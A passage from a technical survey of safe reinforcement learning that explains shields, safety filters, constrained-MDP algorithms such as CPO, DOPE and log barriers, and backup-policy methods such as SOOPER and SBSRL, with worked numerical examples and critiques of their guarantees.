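2. With two steps left, level 6 is unsafe, and with three left, level 4 is unsafe.
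3. The learner may therefore light the burner only at level 3 or below.

The guarantee is certain as long as the model includes every outcome that can happen. A faulty burner that raises the temperature by three levels would break the guarantee. Kushwaha and Biron consider this dependence on prior information about the system the main drawback of the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced. They also report that the shielded agents learned better than unshielded ones.

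A *probabilistic* shield allows actions that carry a small risk. For example, if each burner step raises the temperature by two levels with probability 0.1 and by one level otherwise, lighting the burner at level 4 leads to level 10 with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A shield with a limit of 1% risk per decision would allow it. Since such risks add up over many steps, a shield that limits the risk for a whole run has to track the risk the learner has already taken.

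Building a shield requires going through every state of the model, including every combination of the variables it tracks. This takes far more computation when several agents share the same space. Four robots on a grid of 100 squares, for example, have 10⁸ joint positions. Kushwaha and Biron describe a project that compared one shield for all the agents with separate shields for small groups. If the four robots were split into two pairs, each pair's shield would cover only 10⁴ joint positions, but the pairs would need some way to avoid each other.

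The table compares the four kinds of filter using the tests described here. For predictive filters, it also uses a later test from *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), in which a simulated cart had to balance a pole within safety limits.

| Filter | Designer supplies | Strength of guarantee | Computation | Most demanding test | Typical failure |
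|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Valid h, approximate model | Certain with an exact model, otherwise as good as the error bars | One small quadratic program per step | One car in a simulated line of five | h ignores a limit of the motor or brakes |
| Reachability | Model, disturbance bounds | Certain within the bounds | Large table in advance, then a look-up | Vertical flight of a real quadrotor | Real disturbance exceeds the bounds |
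| Predictive filter | Model, error limit, small known safe set | High probability over the whole run | One planning problem per step | Simulated pole on a cart | No plan exists after an unexpected push |
| Shield | Finite model, rules | Certain, or a stated risk | Pass through all states in advance | Several agents in a finite model | An outcome is missing from the model |

The only test on real hardware used the method that scales worst.

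### Filters that learn what is dangerous

Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, estimates the safe set from examples instead of calculating it from a model. As Yang and colleagues briefly describe it, a neural network learns from previously collected data which states and actions are safe. While the network classifies the situation as safe, a task policy acts. Otherwise, a *recovery policy* takes over and tries to bring the system back to safety.

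This method doesn't need a barrier function, disturbance bounds or equations of motion, so it can handle systems where nobody could write these down. But the network can only learn to recognise danger if its data include failures or something close to them. If all the data came from the middle range of system B, where it behaves like the harmless system A, a network could fit them perfectly by rating every state as safe. It would then let the learner enter the states where system B breaks.

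The failures used for training may come from an old accident log or a simulator, and some machines can fail a few times under supervision without serious damage. Yang and colleagues note that the method depends heavily on how much of the system's behaviour the data cover, and that such data are often scarce where safety matters most. Even with good data, the network's ratings are estimates without a proven error limit. A learned filter may therefore prevent most accidents, but it gives no guarantee during learning comparable to that of the other filters.

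### The price of caution

A filter that allows for disturbances also restricts the system when no disturbance occurs. In the first wall example, the filter that allows for a disturbance of 0.1 limits the speed to 2(1 − x) − 0.1. In still air, a robot that always pushes forward will stop at x = 0.95. If the filter allows for 0.5, the robot stops at 0.75. If a disturbance could be as strong as the car's brakes, no forward speed would be safe. If the best policy requires working close to the wall, the learner will never find it.

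Yang and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that this is a general weakness of filters. They write that the constraints people design for filters are "usually too restrictive" and make the safe set unreasonably small. They think methods that enlarge the safe set during learning can explore more, though it remains unclear whether those methods reach the largest possible set. Their experiments do not compare the two approaches directly, so this is more a judgement about the literature than a measured result.

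The criticism applies more to some filters than to others. In Cheng and colleagues' method, better data narrow the error bars, so the filter allows more actions, but h stays fixed and the safe set never grows. Fisac and colleagues recalculate the safe set. A predictive filter has no fixed boundary. As its model improves, it finds escape routes from more states, so the learner can explore further.

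Looser limits also carry risks. In the second quadrotor flight, ten seconds of data produced a safe set that was too large. Fisac and colleagues leave this trade-off to the designer, who sets the confidence level used to calculate the disturbance bounds and the drop in confidence at which the filter intervenes.

### What overrides do to learning

When a filter replaces an action, the learner receives a reward for an action it did not propose. At x = 0.8 in the wall example, proposals of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 all lead to the same speed of 0.4 and the same reward. If the learner records its proposals, the rewards do not distinguish between them, and it may keep proposing 1.0. If it records the speed of 0.4 instead, an on-policy algorithm will wrongly treat that action as one its own policy chose. Off-policy algorithms handle such records better.

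Fisac and colleagues report that in the first quadrotor flight, constant interventions slowed learning at first because the data contained little information about how the drone would behave under the learner's own commands. Learning sped up once the learner could keep control for longer.

Cheng and colleagues address the problem by training a second neural network, after each round of training, to imitate the filter's past corrections. In the next round, the program adds this network's output to the learner's proposed action before the filter checks the sum. If the learner had been steering toward an obstacle and the filter had been steering around it, the combined action now starts out steering around it, and the learner improves on that. The filter can still correct the combined action, so errors in the second network can't make the system unsafe, although they do invalidate a theoretical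 bound on performance. By the end of training on the pendulum, the filter no longer intervened.

The filtered agents also learned faster than the unfiltered ones. This does not prove that filtering itself speeds up learning, because only the filtered agents had an approximate model. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the second network.

Wabersich and Zeilinger propose a simpler view, in which the machine and its filter form one new system that is safe for any action. In this system, a proposal of 1.0 at x = 0.8 moves the robot at 0.4, so the learner's records need no correction. But the system changes whenever the filter's model does, so the same proposal may later move the robot at 0.6.

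A policy trained this way may also depend on the filter. The learner can earn a high reward while proposing full speed towards the wall, because the filter always slows the robot down. If the operators then remove the filter to save computing power, the robot will crash. They can instead keep the filter permanently, or penalize the learner for each intervention during training. Kushwaha and Biron describe human supervisors who use penalties in a similar way. A penalty encourages the learner to slow down by itself, but a large one can also keep it away from the edge of the safe set when the best actions lie there.

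## Limits on expected cumulative cost

A safety filter judges one action at a time, whereas the budget in a CMDP limits the expected total cost of a run.

Linear programming can solve a finite CMDP if the dynamics are known. The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these numbers. Learning is harder than in an ordinary MDP, where a program can work backwards from the end and find the best action for each state separately. Under a budget, cost incurred in one state leaves less of the budget for the others, and the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 on a short route with an expected cost of 1, and 6 on a long route with no cost. With a budget of 0.25 per trip, the best policy takes the short route on a quarter of its trips and earns 7 on average.

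### A price on cost

*Lagrangian methods* replace the budget with a price ν. An ordinary learning algorithm maximises the reward minus ν times the cost, and after each round the program adjusts the price:

ν ← max(0, ν + α (J − d))

Here J is the expected cost of the current policy, d is the budget and α sets the speed of adjustment.

Suppose α is 3, the price starts at 0, and the robot always picks the better route at the current price. It takes the short route for two rounds, each at four times the budget, and the price climbs to 4.5. The long route is now better, so the robot takes it until the price falls to 3.75, then switches back. From then on it takes the short route once in every four rounds. The price rises only after the robot has exceeded the budget, so this method cannot keep the robot within the budget while it learns.

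The average cost over each four-round cycle is exactly the budget of 0.25, and many theorems about CMDPs guarantee only that the average cost stays within budget. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, distinguish a sum in which rounds below budget offset rounds above it from *hard violation*, which adds up only the excesses. In the robot's cycle, one round is 0.75 over budget and the other three are each 0.25 under, so the first sum is zero, while the hard violation grows by 0.75 per cycle.

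Starting with a high penalty weight avoids the early violations but can reduce reward. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried a starting weight of 1,000 on a simple simulated robot, which stayed within its cost limit but earned much less reward. They also simulated a four-legged "ant" robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for every step outside a strip. When the weight started at zero, the ant roughly met its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the weight could adjust. Fixed weights did no better on the ant task. A weight of 1 led to huge costs, and with a weight of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

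### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm, CPO, checks the budget before each update. It has to predict the cost of a policy that the agent has never run, using data from the current one. The prediction uses the *cost advantage* A(x, u), which is the extra expected cost of taking action u once in state x and then returning to the current policy. CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

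J + (average of A) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

where the average covers the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take there. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the prediction is accurate only for small changes. CPO therefore also limits the average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far their action probabilities differ, to some small number D.

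Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2D) γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

where A_max is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. At γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 × A_max. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 100. The bound therefore rules nothing out once A_max exceeds about 0.07. In the experiments γ was 0.995, which raises the multiplier to about 5,600.

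Smaller updates tighten the bound, partly because A_max also shrinks when the policy changes less. Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that would keep every policy within budget if the program started from a safe policy and could calculate each update exactly. They rejected it because its steps would be too small to be practical.

The practical algorithm adds further approximations. It treats the expected cost as linear in the policy's parameters. Suppose the expected cost is 4, the budget is 5 and the cost rises by 2 per unit of some parameter. Under the linear approximation, the parameter can increase by 0.5. If the true cost after a change of z is 4 + 2z + z², the new policy's expected cost will be 5.25, which exceeds the budget. The algorithm also estimates the slopes from samples. If no small step appears to meet the budget, it makes a recovery update that only reduces cost.

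The team tested CPO on a point-shaped robot, the ant and a humanoid with 102 state variables, all in simulation. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit on every task, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or became too cautious. In most of these tests, the cost also included a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. CPO's results are partly due to this extra margin, which almost completely made up for its approximation errors.

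### Final cost and training cost

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei published Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Achiam had also helped develop CPO, but in their comparison Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms met the cost limits more reliably than CPO did. They suggested that the new tasks were harder than those on which CPO had done well.

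Safety Gym also reports the average cost over the whole of training, because an agent whose final policy has a low cost may have behaved dangerously while learning. Suppose two agents each train for 10,000 episodes and finish with the same cost per episode, at the limit of 25. The first stays at 25 throughout, for a total of 250,000. The second averages 100 for the first 3,000 episodes and then drops to 25, for a total of 475,000.

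### A Lyapunov function for the budget

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, split the budget into a limit for each state. They start from a *baseline policy* already known to meet the budget and define a function L with three properties:

- L is zero at the end of an episode and never negative.
- At the starting state, L is at most the budget d.
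- At every other state and at the start, c(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) under the baseline, where c(x) is the cost of the current step and x′ is the next state.

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality at every state also meets the budget. Applying the inequality at the starting state, and then again to each L(x′) until the episode ends, shows that the value of L at the start is at least the total expected cost. Since that value is at most d, the total expected cost is also at most d.

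The baseline's own expected remaining cost satisfies these conditions, but it leaves little freedom to try anything else. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance for each remaining step:

allowance = (budget − baseline cost) / expected number of steps

If the baseline's expected cumulative cost is 6, the budget is 10 and an episode lasts 20 steps, the allowance is (10 − 6)/20 = 0.2 per step, and L starts at 6 + 20 × 0.2 = 10. At each state, the new policy may make the expected value of L at the next step at most 0.2 higher than under the baseline. Suppose the baseline's action leads to a state where L is 5, and a shortcut leads to one where L is 6. The new policy may take the shortcut with probability 0.2, which gives an expected value of 5.2.

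The improved policy then becomes the next baseline. If its expected cumulative cost is 8, the next allowance is only 0.1. If the calculations are exact, every policy in this sequence stays within budget and performs at least as well as the one before.

The sequence may still stop short of the best policy. Chow and colleagues prove that the best policy satisfies the per-state limits if the baseline is close enough to it. With the numbers above and a cost of at most 1 per step, however, the two policies' action probabilities could differ by no more than half a percentage point in any state. A designer with such a baseline would have little left to learn, and could not check the condition without knowing the best policy.

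Unlike the Lyapunov functions of control theory, this L does not guarantee convergence to a goal state. For example, a robot that stands still in a harmless spot until time runs out stays within any cost budget but never reaches its destination.

Han, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems with Uniformly Ultimate Boundedness Stability*, make the same criticism of CPO and of Chow and colleagues' method. They add that an agent with no tendency to return to safety may break its limits after a slight disturbance. They instead require the cost at each moment to fall below a threshold within a finite time and stay there, as when a car pushed off the road gets back onto it. They report better reward and safety than the earlier methods on simulated legged robots, robot arms and a quadrotor. However, they only require their Lyapunov function to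 decrease on average over the states the system visits, so it can still rise at a few rare and dangerous ones.

Chow and colleagues tested their method on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent had to reach a goal quickly, and each step on an obstacle added 1 to the cumulative cost. With known dynamics and a cautious baseline, their safe policy iteration performed well and stayed within the cost limit at every density of obstacles. The Lagrangian method found nearly optimal policies on most grids but exceeded the limit when obstacles were dense. Two older methods with more conservative constraints stayed safe but hardly improved on the baseline.

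For unknown dynamics, trained neural networks estimate the baseline's remaining cost and remaining time, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of these estimates. The experiments also started the agents with random policies to make the task harder, which removed the safe baseline that the theorem assumes. Once an agent had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe. The results are good evidence that the method can preserve safety, but these agents had to find a safe policy by trial and error.

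### Zero violation in finite problems

In problems with finitely many states and actions, an agent can count how often each action leads to each state, and a theorem can cover the learning process from the first episode. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, assume episodes of a fixed length H and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The designer must also supply a baseline policy with a known expected cost d_b below the budget d. Their algorithm works as follows:

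1. Run only the baseline for the first K₀ episodes.
2. Use the counts to find all the dynamics that are still plausible.
3. Raise the estimated cost of each action by its measurement error plus H times the error in the dynamics, since a wrong next state can change the remaining cost by at most H.
4. Raise the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions to encourage exploration.
5. Choose the policy and the plausible dynamics that together give the highest adjusted reward while keeping the adjusted cost within budget. Run this policy for one episode and return to step 2.

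Choosing favourable dynamics in step 5 can understate a policy's true cost, but the extra cost from step 3 is at least as large as any such understatement. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the budget.

The theorem also limits *regret*, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with always using the best safe policy. With S states and A actions, regret grows no faster than

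S H³ √(A K) / (d − d_b)

apart from constants and logarithms. The loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. A baseline that uses almost the whole budget makes the bound worse, because little cost is left for experiments.

The number of baseline episodes, K₀, grows with S² A H⁴ / (d − d_b)². One test used a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets, which could use a fast, expensive connection or a slow, cheap one. The test had 21 states (S), two actions (A) and ten steps per episode (H), with a budget (d) of 5 and a baseline cost (d_b) of 1. Without its constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes before the agent may try anything new.

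In this test and another with three states, DOPE never exceeded the expected budget over 20 runs. An earlier algorithm with the same guarantee, OptPess-LP, was so conservative that it kept returning to the baseline and lost far more reward than DOPE. OptCMDP, which allows violations, learned fastest on the media player but went well over budget. Changing the baseline affected DOPE's regret only modestly.

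Yu and colleagues found a minor flaw in the proof, which requires that the uncertainty penalty never grow as data accumulate. DOPE's penalty can grow. They supply a replacement that works, and their own algorithm, DOPE+, reduces H³ in the regret bound to H^2.5. This improves only the growth rate. Their penalty contains a term of 10⁴ H² S² divided by the number of visits, again ignoring logarithms. For the media player, that term alone exceeds 10, the highest possible cost of a whole episode, until the agent has taken the same action in the same state at the same step about 44 million times.

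Without a known safe baseline, the guarantee cannot cover the start of learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that starts with an estimation phase, which may violate the constraints, and proves that with high probability no policy violates them afterwards. If the phase lasts 1,000 episodes and each can exceed its limit by at most 10, then with high probability the total violation is at most 10,000, however long the agent runs.

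Some theorems cover only the policy that the algorithm finally returns, so the policies used during learning may still exceed the budget. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that when a small violation is acceptable, learning takes about as many episodes as in an ordinary MDP. If the returned policy must not violate the budget at all, the bound on the number of episodes grows by a factor of H²/ζ², where ζ measures how far below the budget a policy can keep its expected cost. For ten-step episodes and ζ = 1, that factor is 100.

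### Log barriers

Counting states is impossible for a robot with continuous measurements. *Log-barrier methods* instead adjust the parameters of a policy and make the objective fall steeply near the limit. If m is the margin between the budget and the policy's expected cost, the agent maximises

expected reward + η log(m)

where η is a small positive number. As m approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. This barrier applies to the expected cost of a whole policy, whereas the barrier functions in safety filters apply to individual states.

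Suppose a policy has one parameter z, its expected reward is z and its margin is 1 − z. The objective is highest at z = 1 − η, so the agent settles at 0.9 when η = 0.1 and at 0.99 when η = 0.01. As η shrinks, the agent gets closer to the limit at z = 1 but stays inside it, with slightly less reward than it would get at the limit.

The barrier alone does not prevent a violation, because a single large update could move z from 0.9 to 1.1. The program has to measure the margin first, then keep each step small compared with it. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1, estimating a margin of 0.1 to within 0.05 takes about 400 episodes. Estimating a margin of 0.01 to within 0.005 takes about 40,000.

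In *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) turned these rules into an algorithm called LB-SGD. They prove that, with high probability, every set of parameters it tries meets the constraints. The proof requires a limit on how fast the functions' slopes can change, but not a Gaussian process or a bound on a kernel norm. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) notes that the guarantee also depends on a safe starting point and on the prescribed rules for step size and sampling.

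With d parameters and only noisy measurements of reward and cost, the number of samples needed grows as d²/ε⁷, where ε is the permitted error. Doubling the number of parameters therefore quadruples the samples, whereas the number SafeOpt needs can grow exponentially with d. But halving ε multiplies the samples by 128. For convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues estimate that staying safe multiplies the samples needed by about 1/ε³ compared with methods that know the constraints in advance.

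For general problems, their proof shows only that the algorithm reaches a point where small changes no longer help. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that in a CMDP, under further assumptions about the policy class, such a point is close to the best policy, apart from an error caused by the limits of that class. The paper also compares LB-SGD with other algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters. The table gives some of its results, with the growth rates converted into the effect of halving the permitted error. A simulator here can start from any state and action.

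| Algorithm | Guarantee about the budget | Needs a simulator | Halving the error multiplies samples by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | Average excess at most ε | Yes | 4 |
| C-NPG-PDA | Average excess zero | No | 16 |
| RPG-PD | Last policy within budget | Yes | 16,384 |
| LB-SGD | Every policy within budget, with high probability | No | 64 |

The table shows that C-NPG-PDA, which also works without a simulator, achieves its faster rate by giving up safety during learning. It cannot show which algorithm would need the fewest samples on a particular robot, because the algorithms use different classes of policy and the table leaves out constants.

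### One crash in ten episodes

An agent can meet its budget at every stage of learning and still have disasters, because the budget may permit them. As with the pendulum's falls earlier, if a crash costs 1, a budget of 0.1 allows one crash in every ten episodes. DOPE would correctly record zero violation for a policy that crashed about 100 times in 1,000 episodes.

In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a robot earned reward for collecting apples, incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it touched, and had a cost budget of 0.1 per episode. Each policy update used 50,000 steps, in episodes of 15 steps, so a robot that met the budget exactly would touch about 330 bombs per update. This is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable if the bombs stood for pedestrians.

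Lowering the budget works for moderate risks, but for very rare crashes it is impractical to confirm from experience that a policy meets the budget. After n episodes without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is about 3/n. Showing that a policy crashes less than once in a million episodes would therefore take about three million crash-free episodes, and the agent would need to repeat them for each new policy unless it could reuse what it had learned about the dynamics. DOPE reuses its data, but the number of baseline episodes it needs, K₀, grows with 1/(d − d_b)². With a budget of one in a million, the gap d − d_b is at most one millionth, so DOPE needs at least a trillion times as many baseline episodes as it would with a gap of 1.

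Limits on expected cumulative cost do suit the examples in Bura and colleagues' paper, which are the average power of a radio transmitter and how often a self-driving car brakes or accelerates. Passengers suffer no lasting harm if the car brakes often on one trip and rarely on the next.

For crashes, a stricter approach is to require the limit to hold with probability 1. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) sets such a limit on the cost of each step and, much like a shield, works backwards from the last step to find the safe actions. An action with a one in a million chance of leading to a crash is then forbidden, whatever reward it offers. But to rule out that action, the agent has to know that it can lead to a crash, and it may take a million tries to see one. The agent can therefore still crash during learning, even though the constraint forbids it.

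Risk-based constraints fall between these two. A common one limits the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst episodes, say the worst 5%. Suppose one policy has a cost of 5 in every episode, and another has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 100 in the rest. Both average 5 overall, but over the worst 5% of episodes the first averages 5 and the second averages 100. Limiting the conditional value at risk to 20 would allow the first policy and rule out the second.

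If the only possible costs are 0 and 1, however, this constraint is equivalent to a lower limit on expected cost. Limiting the average of the worst 5% of episodes to 0.1 permits a crash in one episode out of 200, instead of the one in ten permitted by the same limit on the average of all episodes. The constraint also slows learning, because only one episode in twenty provides information about the worst 5%.

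Another kind of constraint limits the probability of failure directly. Usmanova and colleagues note that solving problems with such constraints usually takes either many unsafe measurements or prior knowledge of the constraints' structure. Changing the measure of risk therefore does not remove the need for a safe start. A designer may do better to prevent collisions with a filter and use the budget only to limit wear.

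## Learning from a cautious starting policy

Engineers who want a robot to learn often already have a simulator of it or a log of its past behaviour. These may be too inaccurate to train a good policy but still accurate enough to train a cautious one that keeps far from obstacles and earns little reward. In 2025 and 2026, several algorithms used such prior knowledge to keep an agent safe while it improved on the real system. Two of them used neural networks and ran on a real race car. All the algorithms define safety by a cost budget, as in a CMDP, and are designed to keep every policy within that budget from the first episode onwards.

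### When the backup policy takes over

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues presented in January 2026, lets the learner act as long as the backup policy could still finish the episode within the budget. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If the sum is below the budget, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

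Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. If the agent has used 4 and is predicted to use 5 more, the sum is 9 and the learner continues. If it has used 7 and is predicted to use 4 more, the sum is 11 and the backup policy takes over. The agent may still stay within the budget, because the predicted 4 includes the effect of the learner's proposed action, perhaps a fast turn close to an obstacle. If the backup policy would use only 2.5 from the same state, the total will be 9.5.

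Unlike a filter based on state constraints, this rule lets the agent enter states that incur a cost, as long as it can still keep the total cost within the limit. The agent can therefore collect data in states that the backup policy would avoid.

The prediction has to allow for errors in the learned model. Finding the worst dynamics that fit the data is intractable, so SOOPER uses the model's average prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty:

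Q(x, u) = E[ sum over future steps of γᵗ ( c + λ s ) ]

Here c is the cost of a step, s is the model's uncertainty at that step, and λ is the weight on that uncertainty. If the backup policy's predicted cost over 20 steps totals 3, with an average uncertainty of 0.05 and λ = 2, the uncertainty term adds 2 × 20 × 0.05 = 2, and the estimate is 5.

The theory requires a much larger λ:

λ = C γ (1 + √q) β / ((1 − γ) σ)

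where q is the number of state variables, σ the noise level, β the width of the error bars and C usually the highest possible cost of a step. With γ = 0.99, q = 4, σ = 0.1, β = 2 and C = 1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.01 would then add 59 to the predicted cost of each step, although no step can really cost more than 1, and the learner would hardly ever get to act. In the experiments, λ was a setting that the team could vary. On a simulated cart-pole, higher values made the agent keep to its budget more reliably and cost it little reward.

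### Learning to do without the backup

The learner trains in the learned model, where it can try any action. An episode in the model ends wherever the backup policy would take over on the real system. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the backup policy would earn from there.

Suppose a fast route earns 8 before it triggers the switch, after which the backup policy would earn 3 more, for a total of 11. A slightly slower route never triggers the switch and earns 14, so the learner chooses it. Because ending episodes early already makes unsafe routes unattractive, the learner needs no separate penalty for unsafe behavior, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training.

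Wendl and colleagues tested a version without these endings. The agent then received no signal that the backup policy would intervene, and its costs remained high on the simulated cart-pole and race car. With the endings, the agent relied on the backup policy less as training went on.

The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states improve the model, which may help the learner discover a better route. The data also reduce the penalty for uncertainty, so the backup policy takes over later. Suppose the agent has used 6 and the prediction is 5, including a penalty of 2 for uncertainty. The sum is 11, so the backup policy takes over. If more data reduce the penalty to 0.5, the sum is 9.5 and the learner can continue.

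In the cart-pole experiment, the agent got stuck near familiar behaviour when the bonus was too small and neglected the task when it was too large.

### Two theorems and a gap

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The performance theorem limits regret relative to the best safe policy. Over N episodes, regret grows no faster than

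Γ^(7/2) √N

apart from constants, where Γ is the maximum information gain. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), as it does for very smooth kernels but not for all the common ones.

The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The dynamics, reward and cost have known Lipschitz constants.
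- The dynamics have a known norm bound B, and the model is well-calibrated.
- The backup policy meets the budget under all the dynamics that the initial model allows.
- From every state, the backup policy's expected future cost is no higher than the best safe policy's.

The last assumption affects reward more than safety. A backup policy that handles its usual route well but other situations poorly would violate it. Wendl and colleagues explain that SOOPER then converges to the best policy among those from which the backup policy can still take over within the budget.

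The proof of the safety theorem appears to have a gap when the dynamics are noisy. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred no cost so far, and the learner proposes a zero-cost action after which the backup policy would cost either 4 or 14, with equal probability. The predicted cost is 9, so the rule permits the action. After the bad outcome, the backup policy takes over and the total cost is 14. After the good outcome, the learner may continue until its total cost is close to 10. The average is then close to 12, above the budget, even though the agent followed the rule at every step.

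The proof bounds the cost after a switch by averaging over both outcomes, but in this example the agent switches only after the bad one. The argument holds if the system has no noise and always starts in the same state. When noise has little effect on future costs, the excess should be small, and the experiments showed no sign of it.

### Neural networks that disagree

Because Gaussian processes are slow with large datasets and work poorly with many state variables, SOOPER's implementation uses an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn the same dynamics separately. The networks' predictions tend to be close together where data are plentiful and spread out elsewhere, so the program uses their standard deviation as its uncertainty s.

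The spread can be smaller than the error. System B from earlier is harmless in the middle but pushes the state outwards beyond 0.5. Five networks trained only on data from the middle might predict that, if the agent does nothing at 0.6, the next state will be 0.59, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61. Their standard deviation is about 0.006, but the true next state is 1.6. The predictions are close together because all five networks continue the pattern in that data.

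Engineers can check an ensemble against measurements and widen its error bars if they are too narrow. This helps where they have measurements, but the safety theorem requires the error bars to be right everywhere, including places the agent has never visited. Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble's estimates were reliable for the systems they tested, but the theorem covers the neural version only if its calibration assumption holds.

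### Simulated tasks and a race car

The team first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks from a race-car simulator, Safety Gym and RWRL, a benchmark that adds safety limits to standard control problems such as making a humanoid walk. Each starting policy was trained in a simulation whose physics differed from the test's. In the race-car task, for example, the training simulator left out the forces between tyre and ground that the test simulator included.

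All the algorithms in the comparison started from the same policy. They included CRPO and a Lagrangian method, two general CMDP solvers that do not guarantee safety during learning, and SAILR, an earlier algorithm with a backup policy. The team estimated costs by averaging 128 trajectories and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it also matched or beat the reward of every other algorithm that stayed within the budget.

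Two more tests changed where the starting policy came from. In one, the agent had to swing up a pole using only small grey camera images. In the other, the starting policy came from two million recorded transitions of a robot driving to goals among hazards. SOOPER met the budget and improved on the starting policy in both tests.

To test how much the theory's assumption of Gaussian noise matters, the team also added uniform disturbances of up to 0.25 in either direction to the actions, which ranged from −1 to 1. The starting policies had trained without such disturbances, but they were cautious enough to absorb them, so SOOPER stayed within the budget with little loss of reward.

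The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and in the cameras that tracked the car made it harder to control. The starting policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five seeds, the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the starting policy, and the cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. In a second version, the starting policy came from 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved it while keeping the cost within the budget.

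This system is harder than the quadrotor's vertical flight described earlier, which had two state variables, but its safety requirement is looser. The cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so light contact has a low cost, and an expected-cost budget allows an occasional hard collision if the average cost stays low enough. The published curves average the five seeds, so they do not show the worst single run.

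### Exploring first or earning reward at once

SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng published in 2021, also ends the learner's training episodes when the backup policy steps in. It uses an action's cost advantage relative to the backup policy to decide when to intervene. The designer has to choose the reward for an episode that ends this way, whereas SOOPER calculates it from the backup policy. Wendl and colleagues also object that SAILR's performance guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, and that Wagener and colleagues give no conditions that would make this happen.

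One experiment compared SOOPER with SAILR on a task in which a robot had to find a goal half the usual size. Both learners started with a policy trained on the larger goal. SOOPER also used that policy as its backup, while SAILR's backup braked the robot. SAILR stayed within its budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, because a stationary robot collects little useful data. SOOPER's backup keeps the robot heading for the goal. Learners that started from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes, even with a trained policy as their backup.

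ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) separates exploration from the task. The agent first explores within the set of policies known to be safe, ignoring reward, and only then looks for the best policy. The guarantee covers only the final policy's reward, so the agent may perform badly throughout exploration. For example, if the best safe policy earns 100 per episode and the agent earns 10 for 20 episodes and 99 afterwards, it loses 1,800 in reward during exploration, but the guarantee applies only to the final shortfall of 1 per episode. Such a loss is acceptable for a robot in a laboratory, but a machine that has to do useful work while it learns needs a limit on the total loss, which SOOPER's regret bound provides.

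Exploring without regard to reward can also collect data the task doesn't need. For example, a robot that has to cross a room gains little from mapping every corner.

### One budget for many possible systems

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, or SBSRL, which Vignola and colleagues published in May 2026, has no switch during the episode. The program draws M complete versions of the dynamics at random from a Gaussian process. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets a slightly reduced budget in every one of them:

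expected cost in version m ≤ d − Δ, for m = 1, …, M

Suppose the reduced budget is 9 and a fast policy would cost 5, 6 and 12 in three versions. The program rejects the policy because its cost in the third version exceeds 9, even though the average is below 9. After each episode, the program uses the new data to narrow the Gaussian process's error bars and clips every version to fit inside them. If the policy's cost in the third version falls to 8, the agent may use it.

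The real system will probably not be among the M versions. The proof needs only one version that stays within a small distance ζ of the real dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe in that version with room to spare is also safe on the real system. The room needed is

Δ = ζ √q T² C / σ

where T is the number of steps in an episode, C the highest cost per step, q the number of state variables and σ the noise level. Because the program judges whole policies and never switches in mid-episode, the proof avoids the problem with noise in SOOPER's.

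The number of versions must satisfy

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp( −q ( ½B² + φ(ζ) ) ) )

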